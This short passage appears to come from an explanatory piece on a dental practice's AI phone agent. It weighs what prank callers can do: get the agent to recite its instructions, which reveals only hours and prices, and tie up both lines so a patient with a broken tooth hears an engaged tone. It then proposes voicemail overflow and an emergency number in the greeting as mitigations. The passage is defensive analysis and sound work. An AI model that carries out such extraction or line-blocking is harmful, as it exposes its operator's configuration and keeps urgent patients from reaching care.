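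Suppose the man with no toothache rings this agent one evening. If he gets it to recite its instructions, he learns the opening hours and the price list. If he keeps giving unclear answers, the agent offers him a callback after its third request for confirmation. But he can still occupy a line with his long story, and if a second prankster takes the other line, a patient with a broken tooth may hear an engaged tone for up to ten minutes. Both pranksters can ring again after their calls end.

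The practice can reduce this harm without deciding who is a prankster. It can ask its phone company to send calls to voicemail when both lines are busy, and give the emergency number in the greeting. The patient would still wait for a callback about an appointment, but she could get urgent advice straight away.
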